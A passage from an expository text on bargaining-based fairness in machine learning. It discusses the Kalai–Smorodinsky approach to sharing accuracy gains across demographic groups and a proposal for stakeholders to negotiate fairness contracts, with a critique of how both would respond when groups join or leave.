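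*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to a single model that makes predictions for several groups. The disagreement point is a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone. A group's ideal is the most accurate model for that group alone. The method gives every group as large a share as possible of the improvement its ideal model would make over the baseline.

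One test used 2018 survey data to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their age. Age was about ten times as useful for predicting non-white workers' incomes as for predicting white workers' incomes. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each group received.

| Method | White workers | Non-white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize the largest shortfall from a group's ideal | −74% | 82% |
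| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 57% | 57% |

The first method's predictions for white workers were worse than the baseline's. North Dakota is an extreme case, but unequal predictability was common. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor. The possible improvement differed between groups by more than a factor of two in 26 per cent of them, and was nearly equal in only 27 per cent.

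The paper tests what happens when groups get a more flexible model, but not what happens when another group joins. If a third group had the same income pattern as non-white workers, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome would stay at 57 per cent for everyone, while the Nash solution would shift towards the two matching groups. This assumes a fixed baseline, but for classification, Han and colleagues suggest a baseline that depends on the average outcome across the whole population. A new group could change that average and therefore every other group's disagreement point, so an existing group might gain even under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

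Stakeholders could also negotiate over the fairness requirements. *Bargaining Over Bias*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a contract with three terms: how large a disparity between groups is acceptable, how heavily to count harm, and how much accuracy to give up. It compares four negotiation procedures in simulations with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds. The recommended procedure uses medians to narrow the range of possible contracts and then applies Nash bargaining. The simulated stakeholders reached agreement in every round under this procedure, but never under a rule requiring unanimity. Total satisfaction was 4.06, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone.

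This is some evidence that narrowing the options first helps simulated negotiators agree, but comparing totals is not a neutral test of fairness. The Nash solution maximizes a product, so another procedure can produce a higher sum by giving less to the parties who are hardest to satisfy. The median stage may also give newcomers a second way to help their allies, by shifting the median, as they did when the camera groups chose an exposure time.

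None of these projects appears to have tested how its method responds when a stakeholder joins or leaves. Researchers could start with the simulations in *Bargaining Over Bias*, removing each of the 20 stakeholders in turn, rerunning the negotiation, and recording whether any of the other 19 ended up worse off.
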